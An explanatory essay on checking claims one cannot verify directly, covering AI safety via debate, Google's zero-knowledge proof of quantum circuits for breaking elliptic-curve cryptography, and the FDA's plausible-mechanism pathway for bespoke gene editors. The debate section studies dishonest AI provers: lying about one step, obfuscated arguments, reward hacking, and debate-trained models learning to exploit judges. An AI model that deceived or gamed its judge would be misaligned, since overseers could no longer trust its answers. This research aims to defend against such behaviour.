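| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers with proofs, then rewards for proofs the verifier accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
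| Answers with proofs and steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained on answers and proofs was right on nearly all the pairs but failed to give a valid proof for more than a third of its answers. This is a failure of completeness, as when the Lean checker first declined the Riemann proof. The user loses some correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. Showing the model some of the intermediate steps helped most. The model also proved answers whose calculation was longer than the part it had seen, so it was not just copying those steps.

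The experiment only demonstrates the principle, since Euclid's algorithm already finds greatest common divisors almost instantly. Each proof is a single message, so the experiment did not test whether a model can learn to answer a verifier's questions over several rounds. Each new task needs its own verifier and, in this work, its own trained model. Even so, Amit and colleagues think the now common practice of rewarding language models for answers that a program can check is an application of their second training method.

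### When only human judgement defines the right answer

For many tasks, nobody can write such a verifier. Whether a contract protects a client, for example, depends on the judgement of lawyers and courts. In theory, a verifier could treat a lawyer as a black box, something that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. That would not work for sum-check, because it ends by calculating *g*(5, 3), which is not one of the four values in the sum. If *g* were a lawyer's verdict on four clauses numbered (0, 0) to (1, 1), there would be no clause (5, 3) to ask about.

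This is a general problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the theorem IP = PSPACE no longer holds when computations can query a black box. If a result depends on a thousand human judgements, any one of which could reverse it, a prover can lie about just one, and the verifier would have to repeat nearly all of them to find the lie.

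In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover to argue against the first. Suppose an AI called Alice presents an argument with a million steps, and another called Bob says the conclusion is false. Alice states what she has established by the halfway point. If the conclusion is false, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. They divide that half again, and after 20 rounds only one step remains for a person to judge. In a dispute over a large change to a program, the last question might be which version of a library the company uses.

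Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, and their result still holds when the steps depend on human judgement. But it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that an honest debater can always find the other's error.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that assumption. In their version, the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. A person makes a fixed number of judgements, however long the argument is. They checked one of their main theorems in Lean. However, Alice must be able to write out her whole argument in steps so small that a person with enough time could judge them all. She cannot summarize a part and expand it only if Bob objects, even though that would save a great deal of work.

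### Flaws that neither debater can find

Allowing summaries brings back a problem that Barnes described in 2020. Suppose Alice says that RSA-896 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob can quickly show with a primality test that the number is not prime, so both know that she is wrong about at least one range. But to win, Bob has to pick a range that contains a factor, then the right part of it, and so on until he has factored the number, which nobody could do before September 2026. Barnes called this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments also came up in experiments with human debaters.

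*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob the easier task of estimating how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice then picks one claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right. If one claim in ten is false and neither of them can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he is off by about 1 point, so obfuscation gains her very little.

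This guarantee is weaker than sum-check's. It applies on average over many questions, so an individual false answer could still get through. An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Bob may need much more computing than Alice, because the limit on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims per round, which is about a billion for ten claims. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers later found and corrected.

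*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improved on this with a simpler protocol whose guarantee applies to each question separately. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim fails this standard, at most half do, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counted. Bob picks one of those she counted at random and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her. After 16 picks, her chance of not being caught is at most about 1%.

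The papers may need further debate. If the debate goes five levels deep and Bob has a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim at each level, he reaches a false claim that a person can judge in at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1,024, debates on average. By the same calculation as the rule of three, about 3,000 debates are enough to catch Alice with 95% confidence. If each claim leads to 99 more at the next level, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

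Suppose instead that Alice says 50 of 99 papers support her. One false paper would overturn her conclusion, so Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses the debate even if she is right. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better than theirs.

This makes debate more useful for efficacy than for safety. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues use a drug's efficacy as an example of a stable claim, because a few flawed studies will not overturn what a large majority of studies found. But a claim that a drug is safe is maximally sensitive, because a single serious harm overturns it.

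### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that anyone can count on having two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. They show that one prover is enough if the calculation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human answers never changes the result. The verifier can then check a random sample of those answers. One prover is also enough if the black box follows a sufficiently simple polynomial, because "clause (5, 3)" then has an answer.

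Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by asking several people the same question. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its lies on one question. If five people judge each of a contract's 1,000 clauses, the prover can reverse the verdict on one clause by lying about three of the 5,000 answers. One wrong clause can matter, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that companies have lost millions over a misplaced comma.

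| Method | False claims it catches | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-check | All, with a small chance of error | An exact formula defines the right answer |
| Original debate (2018) | All | The honest debater has unlimited computing power |
| Doubly efficient debate (2023) | All, with a small chance of error | The honest debater can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge |
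| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Most, on average over many questions | A true claim has a stable argument, and Bob can use more computing than Alice |
| Li and colleagues' debate (2026) | All, with a small chance of error | A true claim has a stable argument |
| Chen and colleagues' single prover (2026) | All, with a small chance of error | The calculation is robust, or the black box follows a simple polynomial |

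In the methods that rely on human judgement, a "false" claim is one that people would reject if they judged every step carefully. The theorems offer no protection if people would all make the same mistake about a step. In early 1993, for example, a panel of experts might well have found the mouse evidence on fialuridine reassuring.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier who performs every check exactly. People make mistakes, so when a person questions a language model, the strength of the guarantee depends on how often that person gets a check wrong.

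### Experiments with human and AI judges

The theorems do not show how well real judges do, so researchers have tested people and weaker AI models as judges. In many earlier experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped in those experiments, but partly because the quotes gave the judge evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges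 started with a false general belief about the topic.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison called consultancy, a single copy argued for one of the statements, whether true or false, and accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two options. Combining several judges by weighted voting raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

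AI judges were less consistent. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the fall.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a second copy criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of the five pairs of models tested, debate improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference.

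In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge needs a certain level of ability.

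A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. But in the theory, the debaters need many rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can decide. The judges in the experiments could see the whole problem and check an objection directly, for example by running through an input on which the program was supposed to fail. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about debates over arguments too long for the judge to read.

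Researchers have also begun to use debate for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a strong model with rewards from a weaker, fixed model. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. But Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training made models better at mathematics and also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

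## Google's hidden quantum circuits: a zero-knowledge proof in practice

In a debate, a prover has to reveal any part of its argument that the other side challenges. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that it has an answer while revealing nothing else, which is useful when the answer would help a thief or a competitor. The test with the two coloured balls was a zero-knowledge proof, but its only secret was which ball was red. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson used a colouring puzzle to show how to do the same for any secret answer that a computer can check quickly.

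### Proving that a colouring exists without showing it

The puzzle is a network of dots, some of them joined by lines. The aim is to colour every dot red, green or blue so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. This can be extremely hard for a large network, although checking a finished colouring is easy. Suppose a prover has found a colouring and wants to prove it without showing it to the verifier. They repeat the following round many times:

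1. The prover swaps the three colours at random, for example by turning red dots blue, blue dots green and green dots red.
2. The prover writes each dot's colour on a card and locks each card in its own box.
3. The verifier picks one line at random.
4. The prover opens the boxes for the two dots on that line, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

If the prover has no valid colouring, at least one line must fail the check. In a network with 100 lines, the verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking a failing line, so a lying prover passes a round at most 99% of the time and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 1,375 rounds in a row. The boxes stop the prover from changing a colour after the verifier has picked a line. On a computer, scrambled codes replace the boxes. Each code hides a value, and the prover can later unlock it in only one way.

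The verifier sees two different colours in every round but cannot piece the colouring together, because the prover randomly swaps the colours between rounds. A dot that was red in one round may be blue in the next.

The verifier could have produced the record of a round alone. They would pick a line at random, put two different random colours in its boxes, put anything in the other boxes, and open only those two. This record would look just like a real one, even though the verifier made it without knowing the colouring. A real record therefore cannot help the verifier find the colouring, and it would not convince anyone else. The verifier is convinced only because they saw the prover lock the boxes before the prover knew which line to open.

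Computer scientists can translate any claim whose answer can be checked quickly into a puzzle of this kind. For example, someone who knew the factors of RSA-896 could have proved that they knew them without revealing them. Modern methods are far more efficient and can produce a short written proof that anyone can check later without asking the prover anything.

### What Google claimed and withheld

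Bitcoin and many other systems rely on elliptic-curve keys. The private key is a whole number *k* of up to 256 bits. The public key is a point on a curve, which a computer finds by adding a fixed starting point to itself *k* times, using a special rule for adding points. Shortcuts make this quick, but no ordinary computer can work back from the public key to *k* in a reasonable time. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do it, though nobody has yet built one nearly large enough.

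In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a quantum computer able to break elliptic curve cryptography could be much smaller than experts had thought. Most of the nine authors work at Google, and the others are from the University of California, Berkeley, the Ethereum Foundation and Stanford. They counted the logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and the Toffoli gates that the computation would need. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and these gates account for most of the running time.

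One version of the attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The published design with the fewest gates had needed about 200 million, and more than twice as many qubits. Each logical qubit consists of hundreds of physical ones, and the authors estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, about a twentieth of an earlier estimate. Such a machine could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it went through.

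Researchers in this field normally publish their circuits, the sequences of gates a quantum computer would carry out. Google kept its circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) report that Google discussed the matter with the US government, and they urge other research teams to do the same.

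### A proof that a circuit passed a test

The proof covers only one part of the attack, a circuit that adds two points on the curve. It shows that Google has a circuit that uses at most 1,175 qubits and an average of at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and that this circuit gave the right answer on 9,024 pseudorandom inputs. A second proof covers a circuit with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

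Google produced these proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a public program on a private input and proves what the result was. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the toy example of a program that adds two private numbers. The proof shows that the sum was 5, but nobody who checks it can tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

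Google's private input was the circuit. The public program did four things:

1. It calculated a fingerprint of the circuit, which Google published so that it could not later substitute a different one.
2. It used the circuit's own data to generate the 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and checked the output.
4. It counted the gates and qubits and confirmed that they were within the stated limits.

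An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit performs ordinary logic when given one input at a time, but the attack needs a quantum computer because it has to run the circuit on an enormous number of inputs at once.

Readers can work out the cost of the full attack from the cost of one addition. It takes 28 additions, each of which also looks up values three times in a table of 2¹⁶ entries:

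28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 65,536) ≈ 81 million Toffoli gates

This is within the stated limit of 90 million. The same sum for the second circuit gives about 64 million, within its limit of 70 million. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* objects that the proof does not cover this step, and that an error elsewhere in the attack would go unnoticed. The objection is correct but not very serious, because the rest of the attack uses methods that other researchers had already published. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits is less certain, because it assumes engineers can keep error rates low in a machine far larger than any that exists.

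The proof establishes that the circuit passed a test, but not that the circuit is always right. A verifier still has to decide how much confidence the test justifies.

### What 9,024 passes show

If a circuit gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs, the probability that it passes 9,024 independent tests is

(1 − 0.01)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³¹

This is far stricter than the 95% confidence that the rule of three provides. Google needed such a strict bound because nobody watched it run the test. In the cola test, a wrong answer exposes a taster who is guessing, but a prover who works in private can discard a failed test, make a harmless change to the circuit and try again. Every change produces a new set of 9,024 test inputs, because the inputs depend on the circuit's data. The table gives the average number of attempts a cheating prover would need.

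| Inputs that the circuit gets wrong | Average attempts before it passes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 20 |
| 0.19% | 28 million |
| 0.5% | 44 billion billion |
| 1% | 2.4 × 10³⁹ |

Cryptographers generally consider 2¹²⁸ attempts, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, to be impossible. For an error rate of 1%, 8,828 tests would have been enough to require that many attempts. But the table also shows that 9,024 tests cannot rule out an error rate of 0.19%, because that would require only 28 million attempts, which a computer could make.

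Entrants in a public contest to design better circuits for adding points have done this. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which uses the same kind of test. Entrants can attach a 48-bit number that changes the test inputs but not what the circuit does, then search for a number that produces inputs on which the circuit makes no errors. About half of the accepted changes that Long and colleagues examined included such a search. They also adapted the best circuit for use in a full attack and tried it on 100,000 new random inputs. It was wrong on 0.19% of them. At that rate, a typical set of 9,024 inputs would contain about 17 failures.

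Long and colleagues could measure this because the contest's circuits are public. Nobody outside Google could run the hidden circuits on new inputs, so outsiders could not tell from the proof whether the circuits were wrong on one input in a million or one in 500.

Either would be good enough for this purpose, because Shor's method needs the circuit to be right on most inputs, not all. If errors add up, 28 additions that are each wrong on 1% of inputs would make the attack fail at most 28% of the time, and the attacker could run it again. At 0.19%, the attack would fail at most about 5% of the time. Long and colleagues use the same sum but treat it as a rough guide, and Symbolic Software says that Google's paper should have explained in more detail how the errors build up. The test inputs are at least a good match for those in the attack, since both are random points on the curve.

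### An accepted proof of a false claim

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to show a better circuit than either of Google's. Google's software accepted the proof, which was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates.

The circuit gave correct answers on all 9,024 inputs, but it was not a real quantum circuit, and it used almost 6 million Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits had found faults in the program that simulated the circuit and counted its gates. One fault let gates go uncounted, and another let the circuit take steps that a quantum computer cannot perform. The zero-knowledge method worked correctly, since it proved that the program had run and reported these figures. The program was wrong, as Lean's kernel was when it accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

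The forger could have chosen any gate count. Experts would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but a claim of 2 million would have looked like a modest improvement on Google's result. Until the repair, anyone who believed Google's figures was relying partly on the reputation of its researchers.

Google repaired the program, and Babbush and colleagues released a new version of their paper and proofs on 15 April. The unchanged circuits passed the repaired check. The faults had made cheating possible but were not evidence that Google had cheated, and Trail of Bits agreed that they did not affect the scientific claim. Trail of Bits had found them because Google published the checking program with good instructions. It concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and the people who design proof systems rather than in scientific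 experts.

The proof also has an unusual weakness, which Google itself pointed out. The first stage of the software produces proofs that might reveal something about the private input, so Google put them through a second stage, which relies on elliptic curves, to hide it. A large enough quantum computer could therefore forge the proof, so it will become worthless around the time the attack it describes becomes possible.

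### How the secret came out

On 1 June, 63 days after Google's paper, a researcher at the French institute Inria published circuits of nearly the same size and explained how they worked. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use slightly more qubits than Google's but fewer gates.

| Circuit for adding two points | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
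|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, version for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The last row is only roughly comparable with the others because the contest counts gates differently.

The hardest part of adding two points is a division, which a computer can do with a version of Euclid's algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly subtracts, halves and swaps two numbers, and a quantum circuit must record these steps so it can undo them later. Older designs used a lot of memory for that record. Schrottenloher's circuit stores only the choices made at each step, then replays them on another pair of numbers to get the result.

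Google's own researchers had already published this idea in October 2025, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026). Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improved method, admits in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that the team knew anyone could work out the secret from its earlier papers and had not expected it to last the year.

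The figures in the proof also revealed something about the circuit's design. From the number of qubits, Trail of Bits calculated that a circuit as small as Google's had to do the division in less space than 2.59 256-bit numbers would take up. One well-known method needs about 512 extra qubits to keep its steps reversible, so Google must have either avoided that method or found a way to save those qubits. Other researchers then knew which problem to work on, although the circuit itself remained hidden.

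Progress then continued in public. More than 100 people, most of them working with AI agents, took part in the ECDSA.Fail contest, and by 26 July they had a circuit whose qubit count multiplied by its gate count was less than half of Google's figure. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) starts from a published design for the full attack that uses 1,457 qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates, which is about as many qubits as Google's second version and little more than half the gates.

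### The arguments for secrecy and for publication

Babbush and colleagues argue for secrecy by comparing their discovery to a software flaw. Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish the details after there has been time to fix it. This takes a few months for ordinary software, but replacing elliptic-curve keys everywhere will take years, and most blockchains have no way to return stolen money. Publishing nothing would also be dangerous, because people who overestimate the cost of an attack may delay the change. An estimate published without evidence could cause a panic or might be ignored. A zero-knowledge proof seemed to solve these problems, because it supported the estimate without helping an attacker.

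The computer scientist Scott Aaronson at first saw a parallel with 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the result. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson reports that the security experts he most respects rejected the comparison, saying that decades of experience had taught them to publish. He also doubted that the secret would last once other groups knew that a smaller circuit existed.

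Others doubted that secrecy would stop a serious attacker. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (Simon, 2026), a cryptography mailing list discussion, Jeffrey Burdges argued that such an attacker could hire people to reproduce the result. This seems right for any government that could build a large enough quantum computer, since designing the circuit would be a small part of the work.

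Gidney now also prefers open publication, for three reasons. First, announcing a secret draws attention to it, and quantum computing is such a small field that this could multiply the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold. Gidney says that Google's paper led directly to the public contest. Second, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, because nobody has to worry that the search is hopeless. George Dantzig, for example, solved two open problems in statistics as a student after mistaking them for homework. Third, a zero-knowledge proof identifies someone who has the secret, so a criminal or a government knows whom to threaten.

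The first two reasons depend on how hard the secret is to rediscover. Google's was unusually easy to rediscover because its main idea was already in print, so the 63 days are weak evidence of how long a better-protected secret would last. Gidney's third reason is stronger when a secret is harder to rediscover, because threatening the people who know it may then be the only way to get it.

Symbolic Software makes a different objection, which would apply even if the secret had lasted. A zero-knowledge proof lets other researchers confirm only the claim that the prover chose to make. If the prover publishes the circuit, they can also look for mistakes that no one thought to test for, and improve it. Anyone can test Schrottenloher's published circuits on new inputs and see why they work, which Google's proof does not allow.

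Even so, a company could use the proof to decide what to do without seeing the circuit. Symbolic Software considered the evidence incomplete but advised all its clients to design new systems with cryptography that resists quantum computers. If the warning is premature, the clients will have spent some money on larger keys and more complicated software. That would be a small loss compared with the harm from ignoring a correct warning, because attackers could then forge their signatures and read their old messages.

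### What each way of checking gives away

| Evidence | What the verifier receives | What the prover can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | The drug | How the drug works and how the prover found it |
| Factors of a number | The factors | How the prover found them |
| Formal proof | Every step of the argument | How the prover found it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The knowledge that someone has a solution with the stated properties | The solution |

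A clinical trial requires handing over the drug. A chemist with a few pills can usually work out the structure of the molecule, and biologists can then study what it does, as they did with fialuridine. Withholding a dangerous explanation during a trial can therefore delay its discovery but not prevent it. For example, the supplier of an antiviral drug might refuse to explain how it works, but anyone who obtained the drug could use it in a laboratory to find a virus that resists it.

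A formal proof reveals even more. Few people could read the Riemann proof, but it contained every step, and another team soon used Claude to shorten it. Being too long for people to follow therefore doesn't keep a proof secret, particularly from an AI. To hide it, the prover could in principle run a proof checker inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine and publish only the fact that the checker accepted the theorem.

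A zero-knowledge proof reveals the least, but it still reveals the statement being proved. Google had to publish the number of qubits and gates because those figures were the warning. It also revealed that the circuit used ordinary reversible logic and a standard way of grouping the additions, neither of which was surprising. A prover can make the statement vaguer to protect the secret, but then the verifier learns less.

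This kind of proof suits a warning better than a product. Cryptocurrency owners needed to know that an attack was possible with fewer quantum computing resources, but they didn't need to carry it out. A drug supplier, however, eventually has to hand over the molecule because patients need the drug itself.

A zero-knowledge proof can establish less about a drug than about a circuit. Google's program could test the circuit directly because the circuit was a file. No program can test a molecule on patients, so the private input would have to be a file of trial results. A company could prove that this file shows a large benefit and no serious harm, but the proof would still be valid if the company had made up the results.

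## A gene editor for one infant: mechanism in place of a trial

A company can only publish trial results, openly or inside a zero-knowledge proof, if it can find enough patients for a trial. The doctors treating KJ Muldoon, an American baby born in August 2024 with a rare and often fatal liver disease, had a gene editor made for one of his mutations within about six months. They had only one patient, so they had to decide whether to use the editor almost entirely on the basis of its mechanism, whereas the case for lithium depends on trials because nobody knows how it works.

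### The disease and the editor

When the body breaks down protein, it produces ammonia, which damages the brain. The liver turns ammonia into harmless urea, and the enzyme CPS1 carries out the first step. Babies with severe CPS1 deficiency have almost none of this enzyme. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, a 2026 review, estimates that half of them die in early infancy. Doctors can restrict protein in the diet and give nitrogen scavengers, medicines that help remove the waste by another route, until the child is well enough for a liver transplant.

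Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues described KJ's treatment in May 2025 in *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease*. In one of KJ's two copies of the CPS1 gene, a single C had become a T. This turned the instruction for the enzyme's 335th building block into an instruction to stop, so his cells stopped building the enzyme less than a quarter of the way through. His other copy had a different fault.

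The team used a base editor, a protein that changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. A short piece of RNA, the guide, leads it to a matching stretch of about 20 letters. The editor alters the A opposite the faulty T so that the cell reads it as a G, and the cell then replaces the T with a C. Tiny fat particles carry the guide and the instructions for making the editor into the liver. The body breaks these down within days, but the corrected letter remains.

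The evidence that correcting one copy of the gene would help was unusually good. Parents of children with this disease normally have one faulty copy and one working copy, and they are healthy. Liver transplants also control the ammonia, which shows that having the enzyme in the liver is enough.

### The tests before the first dose

The researchers first tried different editors and guides on human cells with KJ's mutation. They then tested the best combination in mice with the same mutation, where it corrected up to 42% of the copies of the gene in the liver. They also gave the treatment to monkeys. Monkeys don't have KJ's mutation, so this test could show whether an animal tolerated the particles and the editor, but not whether the edit would cure the disease.

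The researchers also knew from the mechanism where to look for one kind of harm. A guide can lead the editor to a site that only partly matches, and an edit there could disable a useful gene. If the genome's 3.1 billion letter pairs were in random order, an exact copy of a given 20-letter sequence would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in it. But about 180 sites would match at least 17 of the 20 letters, and about 11 of those would also have the two neighbouring letters that KJ's editor needs. The real genome is not random, so researchers search it by computer, test the guide on human DNA in the laboratory, and check the suspicious sites in treated cells.

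The FDA has since proposed standards for such searches. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on NGS Methods for Genome Editing Products* (2026) summarizes the April 2026 draft, which covers sequencing methods for finding edits in the wrong place and damage to the genome as a whole.

Even a thorough search can miss rare unwanted edits. Suppose the researchers read a suspicious site in 3,000 treated cells and find no edit. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If an infant's liver has 20 billion cells, as many as 20 million could still have an unwanted edit at that site. Most of these edits would do no harm, but a cancer can start from a single cell.

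### KJ's response

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) announced that KJ received his first dose, a deliberately low 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, in February 2025. He received 0.3 milligrams per kilogram about three weeks later and a third dose in April.

In the seven weeks after the first dose, KJ could eat more protein while his doctors halved his nitrogen scavenger medication. He got through viral infections, which are dangerous in this disease because a sick body breaks down its own protein and releases ammonia. He had no serious side effects. In June he went home after 307 days in hospital, and his doctors planned to monitor him for the rest of his life.

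These results are encouraging, but they do not prove how much the editor helped. Half of infants might survive untreated, and KJ had already reached seven months before treatment. The change in his diet and medicine is better evidence, although he was also growing and receiving intensive care. His doctors considered a liver biopsy too risky, so they could not measure how many cells the editor had corrected. The 2026 review rightly treats the case as showing that such a treatment can be made in time, not that it will work in general.

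### The FDA's five conditions

KJ's doctors had permission to treat one patient. Selling such treatments requires approval from the FDA, which normally expects controlled trials. In *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (November 2025), two of the agency's leaders, Prasad and Makary, proposed an alternative for cases where trials are not feasible. They used KJ's treatment as their example, according to AABB's *FDA Leaders Propose New Regulatory Pathway for Bespoke Therapies* (2025). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) pointed out that Prasad and Makary had not explained how the proposal would meet the legal requirement for "substantial evidence" that a drug works.

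The agency answered in a draft dated February 2026, FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It keeps the existing legal standard and proposes meeting it with one well-controlled study and confirmatory evidence, which can include evidence about the mechanism. The study can be the first in which anyone receives the treatment. The framework has five conditions:

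1. The developer identifies a specific genetic, cellular or molecular fault with a clear connection to the disease. Before treating anyone, the developer should have evidence that the patient's mutation helps to cause it. KJ's mutation cut short an enzyme whose absence was known to cause his illness.
2. The treatment targets that fault or something close to it in the chain of causes. A drug that only relieved KJ's symptoms would not qualify.
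3. Doctors know how the disease progresses without treatment. This natural history takes the place of a control arm.
4. The developer confirms that the treatment reached and changed its target. The evidence can come from patients or from the laboratory, which matters when a biopsy would be dangerous.
5. Patients improve, or their disease takes a better course. The developer must show that neither another treatment nor the disease's normal variation is a reasonable explanation.

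Much of the statistical strength of the evidence comes from the third condition. If a disease kills half of untreated infants, five infants given a treatment that does nothing will all survive 1 time in 32. If it kills 95%, two such infants will both survive only 1 time in 400, so two survivors are stronger evidence than five were in the first case. The comparison fails if the untreated patients differed in some other way. For example, infants who fell ill 20 years ago may have died because hospitals then were worse at controlling ammonia. ISPE (2026), an international society of researchers who study medicines in large populations, therefore asked the FDA to specify "contemporary" natural history.

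To reduce this problem, the draft recommends that doctors begin observing patients before treatment, while the laboratory work is still going on, and choose in advance which outcomes to measure, as in an ordinary trial. If a patient who has been getting steadily worse improves quickly and dramatically after treatment, a comparison with that patient's own past may be enough. Slowly progressing diseases require much better records of untreated patients.

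The framework is less of a departure than its name suggests, because its fifth condition still requires patients to get better. A convincing mechanism alone is not enough for a first approval, although Witcher, in *Does The FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway Revolutionize The Way All Risks Are Analyzed?*, describes the framework as a shift from data to mechanism as the main source of information about risk. The mechanism matters more when a developer wants to add another version of an approved treatment.

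In June 2026 the FDA still listed the February document as a draft. In October the agency issued *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), a more detailed document on approving and updating gene editors, and took comments until 27 November. Both documents contain only non-binding recommendations. The agency's leadership has also changed since the original article. Makary had been commissioner, the official who oversees the agency's centres, but *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) names Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner.

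### Approving edits that no patient has received

Many genetic diseases are caused by the failure of a single gene, but that gene can fail in many ways. Prasad and Makary, quoted in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), give the example of a disease with 150 mutations that all have the same effect but may need 150 different treatments. If each treatment needed its own trial, most would never reach a patient.

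Developers can reuse evidence about a gene editor because they can often change only the guide. The February draft would let a developer test a treatment on some mutations, then use a well-supported mechanism to add versions for mutations not in the trial. Each version would still need new laboratory tests.

| Question about a new version | Evidence from earlier patients | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
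| Do the particles reach the liver, and can patients tolerate them? | Useful if the particles and dose are similar | Support for the chosen dose |
| Will restoring the gene treat the disease? | Useful if the edit restores the same normal gene | Evidence that the new mutation causes the disease |
| Will the new guide correct the new mutation? | Little use | Tests in cells containing the mutation |
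| Will the new guide cause edits elsewhere? | Little use | A new search for unintended edits |

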